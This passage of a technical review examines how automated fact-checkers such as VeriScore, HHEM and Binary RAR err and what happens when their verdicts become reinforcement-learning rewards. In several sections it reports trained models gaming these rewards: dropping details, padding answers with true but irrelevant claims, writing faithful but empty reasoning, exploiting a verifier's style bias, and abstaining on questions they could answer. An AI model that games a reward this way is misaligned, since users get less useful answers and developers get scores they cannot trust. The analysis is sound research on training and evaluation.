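The audit also found that 99% of the claims the language model had labelled relevant were relevant, but so were 45% of those it had labelled irrelevant. SAFE's relevance check had a similar weakness. A fact-checker that discards claims labelled irrelevant will therefore often fail to credit a response for correct and relevant information.

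### Web search or Wikipedia

To test the effect of the evidence source, Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims with the same verifier, using only the subject's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's average factual precision fell from 35% to 14%, and the other models that wrote long answers also lost about 20 points.

The Wikipedia article supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, so checking against the article alone would have penalised most of those claims. Nearly every claim with support in the article also had support on the web. Changing the source also moved two of the retrained models from below the untrained one to above it in the ranking.

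Some of the drop may come from how the system searched the article. It used keywords to select 25-word windows, which can miss a paraphrase or split a fact in two. Where the annotators agreed with each other on the Wikipedia verdicts, they confirmed 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections. Using Wikipedia alone therefore did not make an acceptance more trustworthy.

### Unstable claim lists

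When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A response's score can therefore change between runs even with a perfect verifier, because the number of claims changes.

Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 extracted items in the audit were not claims. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them as supported. From another biography, it extracted the claim that the subject was a community leader twice, with only "a" and "an" differing, and counted both.

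The scoring formula can matter even more. One of the retrained models wrote such short answers that many contained no claims. Its factual precision on general requests was 10% if those answers counted as zero and 78% if they were left out. Similarly, raising the budget $K$ in F1@K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's biography score from 0.44 to 0.33 on the same responses.

### Graders for real conversations

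OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fact-checker that the company uses to measure how often its models make errors. The fact-checker is a language model with web access that extracts claims from ChatGPT responses and looks for major and minor errors. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the fact-checker tended to catch more real errors than the people did, so it considered the fact-checker good enough to measure hallucinations. It did not report separate rates for false rejections and false acceptances.

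A 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the error rates measured by the grader. A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows incorrect claims at 4.5% for the GPT-5 reasoning model, 12.7% for its predecessor o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. If people had checked a representative sample, at least 12% of all claims would be ones that the grader accepted and people rejected. That is unlikely for a grader that finds more errors than people do, so the sample probably contained an unusually large share of flagged claims. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on every model's claims.

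Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, now also uses search agents to check the models' claims. The agents have assessed more than 2 million claims from real conversations. They give each claim a probability of being true, which Arena adjusts using a set of verified annotations. This adjustment can make the average accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Arena does not report how often its verdicts agree with human verdicts.

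Arena estimates that 87% of the claims in ordinary chats are true, and 89% in chats where the models can search the web. If search results supported 87 of 100 claims, a verifier with the rough error rates from the VeriScore audit would reject about 23 supported claims and 12 unsupported ones, so about two-thirds of its penalties would be wrong. The audit covered much weaker models, and the error rates may differ for better ones.

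### Error sources by step

These figures come from different systems and kinds of text, so they can't be added up to give a total error rate.

| Step | Measured error | Likely effect on a penalty | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Identical claim lists in two runs for fewer than half of responses; 24 of 300 items were not claims | The same response gets different scores | Amatya and colleagues |
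| Relevance filter | 45% of the claims judged irrelevant were relevant | Correct claims earn no credit | Amatya and colleagues |
| Choice of evidence | The Wikipedia article supported two-fifths of web-supported claims | False rejections | Amatya and colleagues |
| Search and selection | Evidence in the collection did not fully reach the verifier in 31 of 142 errors | False rejections under a strict rule; false acceptances if only refuted claims are penalised | Pavlíček and colleagues |
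| Verdict on a claim with evidence | 35% of rejected claims had support in the search results; 3% of accepted claims did not | Mostly false rejections | Amatya and colleagues |
| Verdict on a claim labelled "not enough evidence" | Definite verdicts on 48 of 65 claims when searching all of Wikipedia | False acceptances where the verdict is "supported" | Pavlíček and colleagues |
| Validation rules | Ten correct verdicts lost and five gained on 293 claims | Depends on how the penalty treats "not enough evidence" | Pavlíček and colleagues |
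| Scoring | Factual precision of 10% or 78%, depending on how answers without claims count | Very short answers score too low or too high | Amatya and colleagues |

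## What happens when an entailment score becomes a training reward?

Training a model on an entailment score makes its output more faithful to the source, but by less than the score suggests. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* by also asking people to check the summaries. Pasunuru and Bansal used an entailment reward in 2018 that compared each summary with a human-written one. Roit and colleagues instead compared each summary with the article, so their reinforcement learning needed no reference summaries.

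### An entailment reward for summaries

The researchers started from a model with 11 billion parameters that had already learned to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. The articles came from XSum, the dataset that Maynez and colleagues studied. During training, the model writes a summary $y$ of an article $x$, and a classifier estimates the probability $P(E)$ that the article entails it. The reward is

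$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(E) + \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. The second term is the KL penalty. Because of the logarithm in the first term, a fall in $P(E)$ from 0.9 to 0.8 costs little and a fall from 0.1 to 0.01 costs a lot.

With this reward, the known solution for the optimum becomes

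$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; P(E)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4 for $\alpha = 0.2$, the two settings Roit and colleagues used. If the classifier scores a faithful summary at 0.5 because of its unusual wording and a rival summary at 1, the faithful summary's odds against the rival at the optimum fall by a factor of 512 with the weaker KL penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 16 with the stronger one ($\alpha = 0.2$).

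Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per system, and had to answer "no" for even a slight deviation from the article. The other rows cover the whole test set:

| | Before RL | Weaker KL (α = 0.1) | Stronger KL (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reward classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Attributable to the article, according to raters | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Covers the important points, according to raters | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
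| Word overlap with the BBC's summary (ROUGE-1) | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Share of words that appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

The reward worked better than filtering the training data with the same classifier. Filtering removed 40% of the examples and raised the raters' figure only to 31.3%, an increase within the margin of error.

Most of the gap between the classifier and the raters existed before training, when it was about 37 points, compared with 38 afterwards. The raters' strict instructions explain some of it. But the classifier missed a growing share of the remaining errors. If the 100 rated summaries are typical, it accepted at least half of the unattributable summaries before training and at least 88% afterwards. A developer who monitored training with the same classifier would see almost no errors left, although raters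 still rejected 43% of the summaries.

Roit and colleagues looked at 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28 of them, the problem was an added detail such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, a detail the researchers describe as true but absent from the article. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it relied on knowledge from its training. An entailment reward can therefore let a model keep true additions that it is supposed to remove.

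The stronger KL setting kept the summaries closer to the starting model's in length and wording. It retained 63% of the improvement measured by the classifier but only 40% of that measured by raters. The starting model had learned from the BBC's own summaries, and raters found only 23.6% of those attributable to the article. Staying close to that model therefore preserved its tendency to add background. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because the researchers also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.3, which makes outputs less varied.

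### Faithful, copied or vague

A model can easily earn an entailment reward by copying from the article, and copying did increase with the weaker KL penalty. A measure similar to the average length of copied passages rose from 0.79 to 0.98 words. That is still very little, since the same measure was 5.5 when a model of the same size, trained to summarise Reddit posts, summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles. FactPegasus, an earlier method without reinforcement learning, copied more than a small model trained with the entailment reward (1.42 against 1.06), yet the classifier accepted fewer of its summaries (62% against 80%). Copying therefore can't explain much of the improvement.

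Dropping details probably explains more of the rise in entailment scores. Roit and colleagues compared summaries of the same articles over the course of training with the stronger KL penalty, and examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed, usually to "entailed". In 27 of them, the model had left out a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. A changed verdict doesn't prove that the lost detail was wrong.

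Raters preferred the shorter summaries for coverage of important points and for conciseness, so losing details did no visible harm in a one-sentence summary. It would do more harm in a long answer to a request for details, where precision could rise while the reader learned less. The same reward also made the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shorten its summaries too much, to about half the length of the references.

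### A reward for each sentence of the reasoning

Reasoning models write many sentences before they answer, and a single reward for the whole response doesn't identify which sentence was wrong. FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation), which Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, introduced, therefore checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. Sentence $j$ gets a score $f_j$ of 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it is neutral. The reward for a response with $N$ sentences is

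$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO converts $R$ into an advantage $A$ for the whole response. FSPO then adjusts it for the tokens in each sentence:

$$\hat{A}_j = \begin{cases} f_j\,|A| & \text{if } f_j = 1 \text{ or } -1 \\ A & \text{if } f_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

Training thus reinforces a supported sentence even in a bad response, and suppresses a contradicted one even in a good response. Neutral sentences are reinforced or suppressed along with the response as a whole. True claims that the evidence doesn't mention are therefore not penalised for being missing from it, as long as the verifier recognises them as neutral. But FSPO uses HHEM, which returns a single support score, so what counts as neutral depends on the thresholds the developers choose. If the verifier wrongly marks a correct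 sentence as contradicted in a response with an advantage of +1.73, that sentence gets −1.73 instead, and training suppresses it.

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions with evidence and about 8,500 maths problems, using ordinary GRPO for the maths. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval-QA, where the model picks the correct answer from two, accuracy rose from 48% to 83%. These gains are measured against the base model before this training, so they include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison on HaluEval-QA and a maths test, FSPO beat both plain GRPO and a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but didn't adjust the advantages. Adjusting the advantages for individual sentences therefore seems to help. Using 4,000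 or 8,000 evidence questions instead of 2,000 brought no further gain on HaluEval-QA.

### Two methods called FaithRL

Two research groups published a method called FaithRL in February 2026. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, combined sentence-level checks with a reward that depends on how good the model was before training. If the starting model answers a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and a share $y_0$ wrongly, then

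- a correct answer earns $+y_0$
- an unnecessary abstention earns 0
- a wrong answer earns $-x_0$.

On MuSiQue, the dataset used for training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started with 59.2% correct answers and 16.3% wrong ones. At these rates, answering an answerable question has a positive expected reward only if the model has more than a 78% chance of being right. For a Llama model that started with twice as many wrong answers, that threshold is 62%. The reward therefore gives the model that initially hallucinated less a stronger incentive to be cautious.

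A verifier also checks each reasoning step against the documents needed to answer the question. In the best-performing version, training reinforces only supported steps in above-average responses and penalises only unsupported steps in below-average ones. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step in an above-average response, that step is therefore not reinforced, whereas FSPO would penalise it.

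These are the Qwen model's averages on three sets of multi-step questions, where "correct" includes abstaining when the documents lack the answer:

| | Correct | Wrong | Unnecessary abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| GRPO with the new answer reward | 79.8% | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| GRPO with step checks | 77.8% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| Full method | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
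| FSPO | 66.0% | 18.3% | 15.7% |

The new answer reward reduced wrong answers much more than the step checks did, and it doesn't need a verifier for the reasoning. The full method gave half as many wrong answers as GRPO at almost the same accuracy, but the model abstained unnecessarily on one question in ten. In Gui and colleagues' tests, FSPO left the model slightly worse than before training, but they were running it as a competitor to their own method.

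The other FaithRL, from Nie, Deng and colleagues' *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), targets small reasoning models. When the final answer is correct, each reasoning sentence gets 1 if HHEM classifies it as supported and −1 if not. When the answer is wrong, every token gets −1. The method also cuts the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there. Having two continuations from the same starting point makes it easier to tell which sentences caused the difference in reward.

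The model learned to earn rewards with sentences in its reasoning that were faithful but added nothing, much as a summary can score well by copying its source. The researchers had to add a penalty for repeating earlier points.

On five sets of questions with source passages, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of faithful answers from 66.2% to 79.8%, as scored by a language model. Plain GRPO raised it to 77.3%, but the model's answers then matched the reference answers less well than before training. The sentence rewards alone, without the repeated continuations, raised the share only to 67.2%.

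The choice of verifier can also determine whether training makes a model more or less faithful. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with HHEM raised the share of faithful answers from 90.1% to 91.5%. When Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM with a general-purpose 8-billion-parameter model, training lowered the share to 83.4%.

### FARCA: rewards for single claims

FSPO and both versions of FaithRL treat a sentence or reasoning step as a unit, but one sentence can contain a true claim and a false one. They also treat every verdict as equally reliable. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) addresses both problems.

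Suppose the reasoning includes the sentence "NVIDIA was founded in California in 1995", and the evidence gives the year as 1993. The verifier's scores here are illustrative:

1. **Find the claims and their tokens.** GPT-4o splits the sentence into claims and returns the exact words behind each one. The claim about the year belongs to "in 1995".
2. **Score the claim.** HHEM returns a support score $h$ between 0 and 1, and the program converts it to a signed score $r = 2h - 1$. If $h = 0.10$, then $r = -0.80$.
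3. **Remove the key evidence.** The program deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim, in this case the one with the year 1993, and HHEM scores the claim again. If $h$ is now 0.30, the new signed score is −0.40, so the score has changed by $\Delta = 0.40$.
4. **Calculate the reliability weight.** A large change suggests that the verdict really depended on the evidence. The weight is

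$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - 0.16)/0.2}}$$

   where 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. For $\Delta = 0.40$, $w = 0.77$.

5. **Blend the advantages.** The tokens of the claim get

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

   If the response has an advantage of +1, this is $0.23 - 0.62$, or about −0.38.

Training therefore makes "in 1995" less likely, even though the whole response was better than average. "In California" gets its own score and keeps a positive advantage if the evidence supports it. Tokens in several claims get the average, and tokens in no claim keep the response's advantage. The average of $w \times r$ over all claims is also added to the response's total reward, along with 1 or −1 for the answer and 1 or −1 for the format.

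Xie and colleagues tested the idea behind the weight on reasoning for 100 questions. HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck all gave correct verdicts more often when removing the key sentence changed their scores more. The researchers also removed a random sentence for comparison.

They then trained two models with 3 billion parameters. The averages below cover SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and HalluQA, a Chinese test of hallucination. All scores are out of 100:

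| | Qwen, SimpleQA | Qwen, average | Llama, SimpleQA | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.3 | 17.9 | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| GRPO on the same data | 2.5 | 23.2 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| FSPO | 1.6 | 20.0 | 2.1 | 16.2 |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | 2.6 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| FARCA | 3.6 | 25.4 | 3.3 | 20.6 |

FARCA has the highest score in every column, but its SimpleQA scores are extremely low. SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts and come without evidence, and a model of this size lacks most of those facts. Better rewards for reasoning over supplied passages can't change that. Plain GRPO with a reward for correct answers produces most of the improvement in the averages, for example 5.3 of Qwen's 7.4 points. HalluQA has only 450 questions, so FARCA's 2.7-point lead over FaithRL there amounts to 12 questions.

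FARCA's maths results are hard to explain. It uses ordinary GRPO for maths problems, yet with Qwen it scored 63.2% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 54.8% for GRPO trained only on maths. If the runs differed in some other way, that difference may also have contributed to FARCA's lead on factual questions.

Removing parts of FARCA had small effects. Qwen's average fell from 25.4 to 24.4 when all tokens in a sentence shared one signal, and by about the same amount when every verdict had full weight. It fell to 24.9 when hard labels replaced the continuous score. All three reduced versions still beat FaithRL.

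### Does FARCA spare claims that the evidence doesn't mention?

Xie and colleagues did not design the reliability weight for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, but the formulas suggest how it affects them. The following analysis uses illustrative scores, not experimental results.

In FARCA, a signed score of zero is meant to be neutral. That requires a support score of 0.5, but HHEM tends to give unmentioned claims less. It gave 0.26 to the summary that named the director of *Boyhood*, for instance. Suppose the reasoning claims that Huang drew NVIDIA's first logo, and HHEM returns 0.30. Removing the most similar sentence changes nothing, because no sentence was about the logo. The change is then 0 and the weight is 0.31, the lowest possible value. The tokens get these advantages:

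| | Response with A = +1 | Response with A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned claim, FARCA's weight | +0.57 | −0.81 |
| Unmentioned claim, full weight | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Contradicted claim (the year 1995), FARCA's weight | −0.38 | −0.85 |
| Contradicted claim, full weight | −0.80 | −0.80 |

In an above-average response, the weight softens the penalty, so training still reinforces the claim about the logo, but less than the text around it. In a below-average response, the weight doubles the penalty, because a claim with an unreliable verdict mostly receives the advantage of the whole response. The weight therefore protects a true but unsupported claim mainly when the final answer is correct.

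The same mechanism can keep false claims from being penalised. If HHEM gives the year 1995 a score of 0.02 with the contradicting sentence and 0.05 without it, the weight is only 0.38 and the tokens get +0.26 in a good response. This may happen often, since most verifiers return scores near 0 or 1, and a single support score barely separates "contradicted" from "not mentioned". Supported claims usually get a weight near 1 because their score drops sharply without the key sentence. But if a second sentence contains the same information, the score barely changes and FARCA treats a sound verdict as unreliable.

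### Separate scores for support and contradiction

A classifier with three labels can distinguish silence from contradiction more directly. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, used one to train models that diagnose heart disease from hospital records and answer bar-exam questions. For diagnoses, the classifier compares the model's reasoning with each section of the record and calculates

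$$g = P(E) - P(C)$$

The program keeps the value furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. With the weights that Tamo and colleagues chose, the total reward simplifies to

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + (g + 1)$$

Reasoning therefore earns 2 points if the record fully supports it, 1 if the record neither supports nor contradicts it, and 0 if the record contradicts it. The model loses one point for reasoning that the record neither supports nor contradicts, the same as for a wrong diagnosis. A correct diagnosis with such reasoning and a wrong diagnosis with fully supported reasoning both earn 3 points in total, including one for the format.

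The method greatly increased support. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and F1, which compares the top three diagnoses with the recorded ones, rose from 37.0 to 54.5. But training without the entailment reward gave more accurate diagnoses:

| | F1 without entailment reward | F1 with it | Support score without | Support score with |
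|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 57.5 | 54.5 | 56 | 77 |
| Gemma 4B | 49.7 | 46.8 | 39 | 54 |
| Gemma 12B | 54.2 | 49.3 | 26 | 38 |

The support score is 100 times the average of $g$. The entailment reward raised it by 12 to 21 points but lowered F1 by three to five points. These changes are consistent with the reward discouraging some correct diagnoses that the record didn't clearly support, though the averages don't show which diagnoses the models lost. The tradeoff may be worthwhile in medicine, since a doctor can check a diagnosis that cites the record.

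The same classifier supplied both the reward and the support scores. When Tamo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different entailment model, the share of correct and supported diagnoses still rose for all five models they trained, but by only 1 to 16 points. They attribute the smaller gains to the second model's lack of medical training, but overfitting to the first classifier could also explain them.

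Even the test of correctness penalised unusual wording. To save time during training, the program counted a diagnosis as correct if its text was similar enough to a recorded diagnosis. When checked against a language-model judge, 98% of the diagnoses the test accepted were correct, but it accepted only 58% of the correct ones. Tamo and colleagues set a strict similarity threshold to avoid rewarding errors, so a correct diagnosis that used a less common synonym often received no reward.

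## What happens when retrieval-based fact-checking becomes a training reward?

Training on a fact-checker's verdicts can cut unsupported claims in long answers by half or more. The reward formula determines whether the answers stay useful, because a model can also avoid unsupported claims by saying little or by adding safe generalities. Developers have tried also rewarding detail and relevance, or using an all-or-nothing reward that penalises only contradictions. Other methods do the retrieval before training or replace it with simple word counts.

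### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to train a reasoning model to write long factual answers. They had found that existing reasoning models did worse than similar models without reasoning. Across six benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% factual precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

VeriScore was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers ran its model calls and searches in parallel. This cut the time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds, with 32 high-end graphics cards for the checking alone. If VeriScore extracts $T$ claims from a response and finds $F$ of them supported, the reward is

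$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The third term is there because true claims can be irrelevant. In an early experiment, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

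Chen and colleagues started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and then trained with GRPO on 4,000 more. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
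|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Optimising precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points but lowered the win rate to 43.5%. The number of supported claims rose, so the answers did not become less detailed by this measure. The researchers attribute the lower win rate to facts that were less relevant to the question. Adding the detail term made the problem worse. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The main model uses only the precision and relevance terms.

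The sizes of the reward terms help explain these results. Suppose 16 of a response's 20 claims are supported, so the first term is 16/21, or 0.76. Padding the response with ten more true but generic claims raises this term to 26/31, or 0.84, a gain of 0.08 even without a detail term. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the detail term adds another 0.05, for a total gain of 0.12. If the padding makes the answer worse than the reference, the response loses the relevance bonus of 0.1. Padding then lowers the total reward when λ is 0 or 0.01 but raises it when λ is 0.1, the setting at which the win rate fell below 50% again.

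Training on preference pairs with DPO gave similar precision (67.8%) but a much lower win rate (37.8%), although the researchers had matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. The pairs were chosen for precision alone, so part of the difference may come from the missing relevance term rather than from DPO itself.

Training and evaluation used different language models as checkers and judges, so the model is less likely to have learned only one grader's quirks. But both checkers follow VeriScore's procedure, and nobody assessed the answers by hand, so independent reproductions matter.

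### Binary RAR: one contradiction forfeits the reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) introduces Binary RAR, short for binary retrieval-augmented reward. It scores the response as a whole instead of counting claims:

1. **Cache the evidence.** Before training, the program searches Google for each prompt and saves up to ten web pages. It discards prompts with fewer than three reliable pages.
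2. **Sample responses.** During training, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt.
3. **Select passages.** The program cuts the saved pages into chunks of 512 tokens. BM25, a formula that ranks text by shared keywords and gives rarer words more weight, picks eight of them.
4. **Check the response in one pass.** A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reads the prompt, the whole response and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
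5. **Assign the reward.** The response gets 0 if anything in it contradicts the evidence and 1 otherwise.

The verifier's instructions allow paraphrases, reasonable inferences and background information that the passages don't mention. Like other rules that penalise only contradictions, this one doesn't penalise a claim that the evidence doesn't address, whether the claim is true or invented. If all the retrieved passages are irrelevant, every response should get a reward of 1, so the prompt gives GRPO no training signal. Each response needs one verifier call and no new web search, compared with about 60 calls for VeriScore.

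The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with a continuous VeriScore reward:

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Hallucination rate, short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

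For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims judged unsupported, and for short answers it is the share of questions answered wrongly. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares answers to everyday requests, and the resulting win rates are adjusted for length.

Binary RAR's advantage on long answers is only about three points. The larger difference is in the AlpacaEval win rate, which the VeriScore reward lowered by 12.5 points even though the researchers stopped that run after 1,000 steps instead of 2,000 to limit such damage. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result for precision alone. A reward from a language-model judge raised the hallucination rate in long answers to 65.4%. The researchers did not test a combination of VeriScore and a judge like the one Chen and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't show that Binary RAR is better than a well-balanced continuous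 reward.

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped about 16 claims per biography that the checker had not judged correct. Some of them may have been true but lacked evidence, and the counts don't show how many.

Training with the binary reward removed many unsupported claims even though the reward does not directly penalise them, probably because every claim risks contradicting the evidence and a response with one contradiction loses the whole reward. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being contradicted, a response with 30 claims earns the reward 21% of the time and one with 14 claims earns it 49% of the time. Adding a claim can never raise a binary reward, however certain and useful the claim is. Factual precision, by contrast, rises when a response adds a claim that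 is more reliable than the rest.

Only the KL penalty keeps answers detailed under Binary RAR. With a KL coefficient β of 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. With β at 0.003, its answers stayed informative. A developer who uses this reward therefore has to monitor the content of the answers as well as the hallucination rate.

The researchers also changed one part of the design at a time. Turning VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5 still made the answers less useful. So did rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, because the model added true but less relevant statements. When the same verifier rated responses from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Binary RAR's results therefore seem to depend on combining a binary score with a check of the whole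 response.

### Abstention

For short questions, Binary RAR gives 1 to a correct answer and also to an admission that the model doesn't know. Only a wrong answer gets 0. The table shows what happened on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The shares of correct answers follow from the reported error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions:

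| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

Most of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers, but overall accuracy also fell. On PopQA, the model avoided about 18 wrong answers for each correct answer it lost. On GPQA, where it knew more to begin with, it avoided fewer than five. The reward is the same for a correct answer and an abstention, so it doesn't discourage the model from replacing a correct answer with an abstention.

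The model retained its knowledge. When the researchers required it to answer every question, its accuracy rose slightly, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

### Why a perfect binary verifier preserves the balance between correct answers

A binary reward has a useful mathematical property: at the optimum, it doesn't favour common correct answers over unusual ones. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the proof. Written in full, the known solution for the optimum is

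$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the training objective for any policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\left[\log Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)\right]$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = p_\beta$. So $p_\beta$ is the unique optimum. Two correct answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ both have $r = 1$, so the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ cancels:

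$$\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a common correct answer half of the time, an unusual correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, each correct answer's probability is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.39, and wrong answers keep a factor of 1. The weights are 3.69, 0.74 and 0.40. Dividing each by their sum, 4.83, gives the new shares:

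| | Common correct | Unusual correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

In every row, the common answer is five times as likely as the unusual one. Both become more likely because they share the probability taken from the wrong answers.

This agrees with the theoretical result in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of responses without errors. "Preserving" must mean that their relative probabilities stay the same, since their total share in the example rises from 60% to 92%. The result also requires that the verifier makes no mistakes. If the verifier rejects the unusual answer, that answer gets the same factor as a wrong one.

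A continuous reward doesn't have this property even when every verdict is right. If two entirely true responses make ten claims each, and the search results support all ten in the first but only nine in the second, Chen and colleagues' precision term gives them 10/11 and 9/11. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of producing the second response rather than the first fall by a factor of 2.5. Binary RAR would give both responses a reward of 1.

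However, training doesn't necessarily reach the optimum. With β as low as 0.003, there should be practically no wrong answers according to the formula, but Qwen3-8B still answered 27% of PopQA questions wrongly after training.

Dymetman also warns that training can concentrate probability on a few correct outputs. A neural network usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, so training selects among imperfect policies. In a toy example, three of five possible outputs are correct, and their ideal shares as β approaches 0 are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One policy keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. In this example, the second policy scores better on the training objective once β falls below about 0.06.

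Binary RAR used much smaller values of β, though the switching point varies. Its benchmarks measure the quality of individual answers, so they don't show whether unusual correct answers stayed as common after training.

### KLCF: checking facts before training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, moved all the retrieval to a preparation stage. Their method, KLCF, begins by having the starting model answer each question eight times. A small model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks them against a local copy of Wikipedia. The results have two uses:

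- **A checklist.** For each question, the program collects the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant facts.
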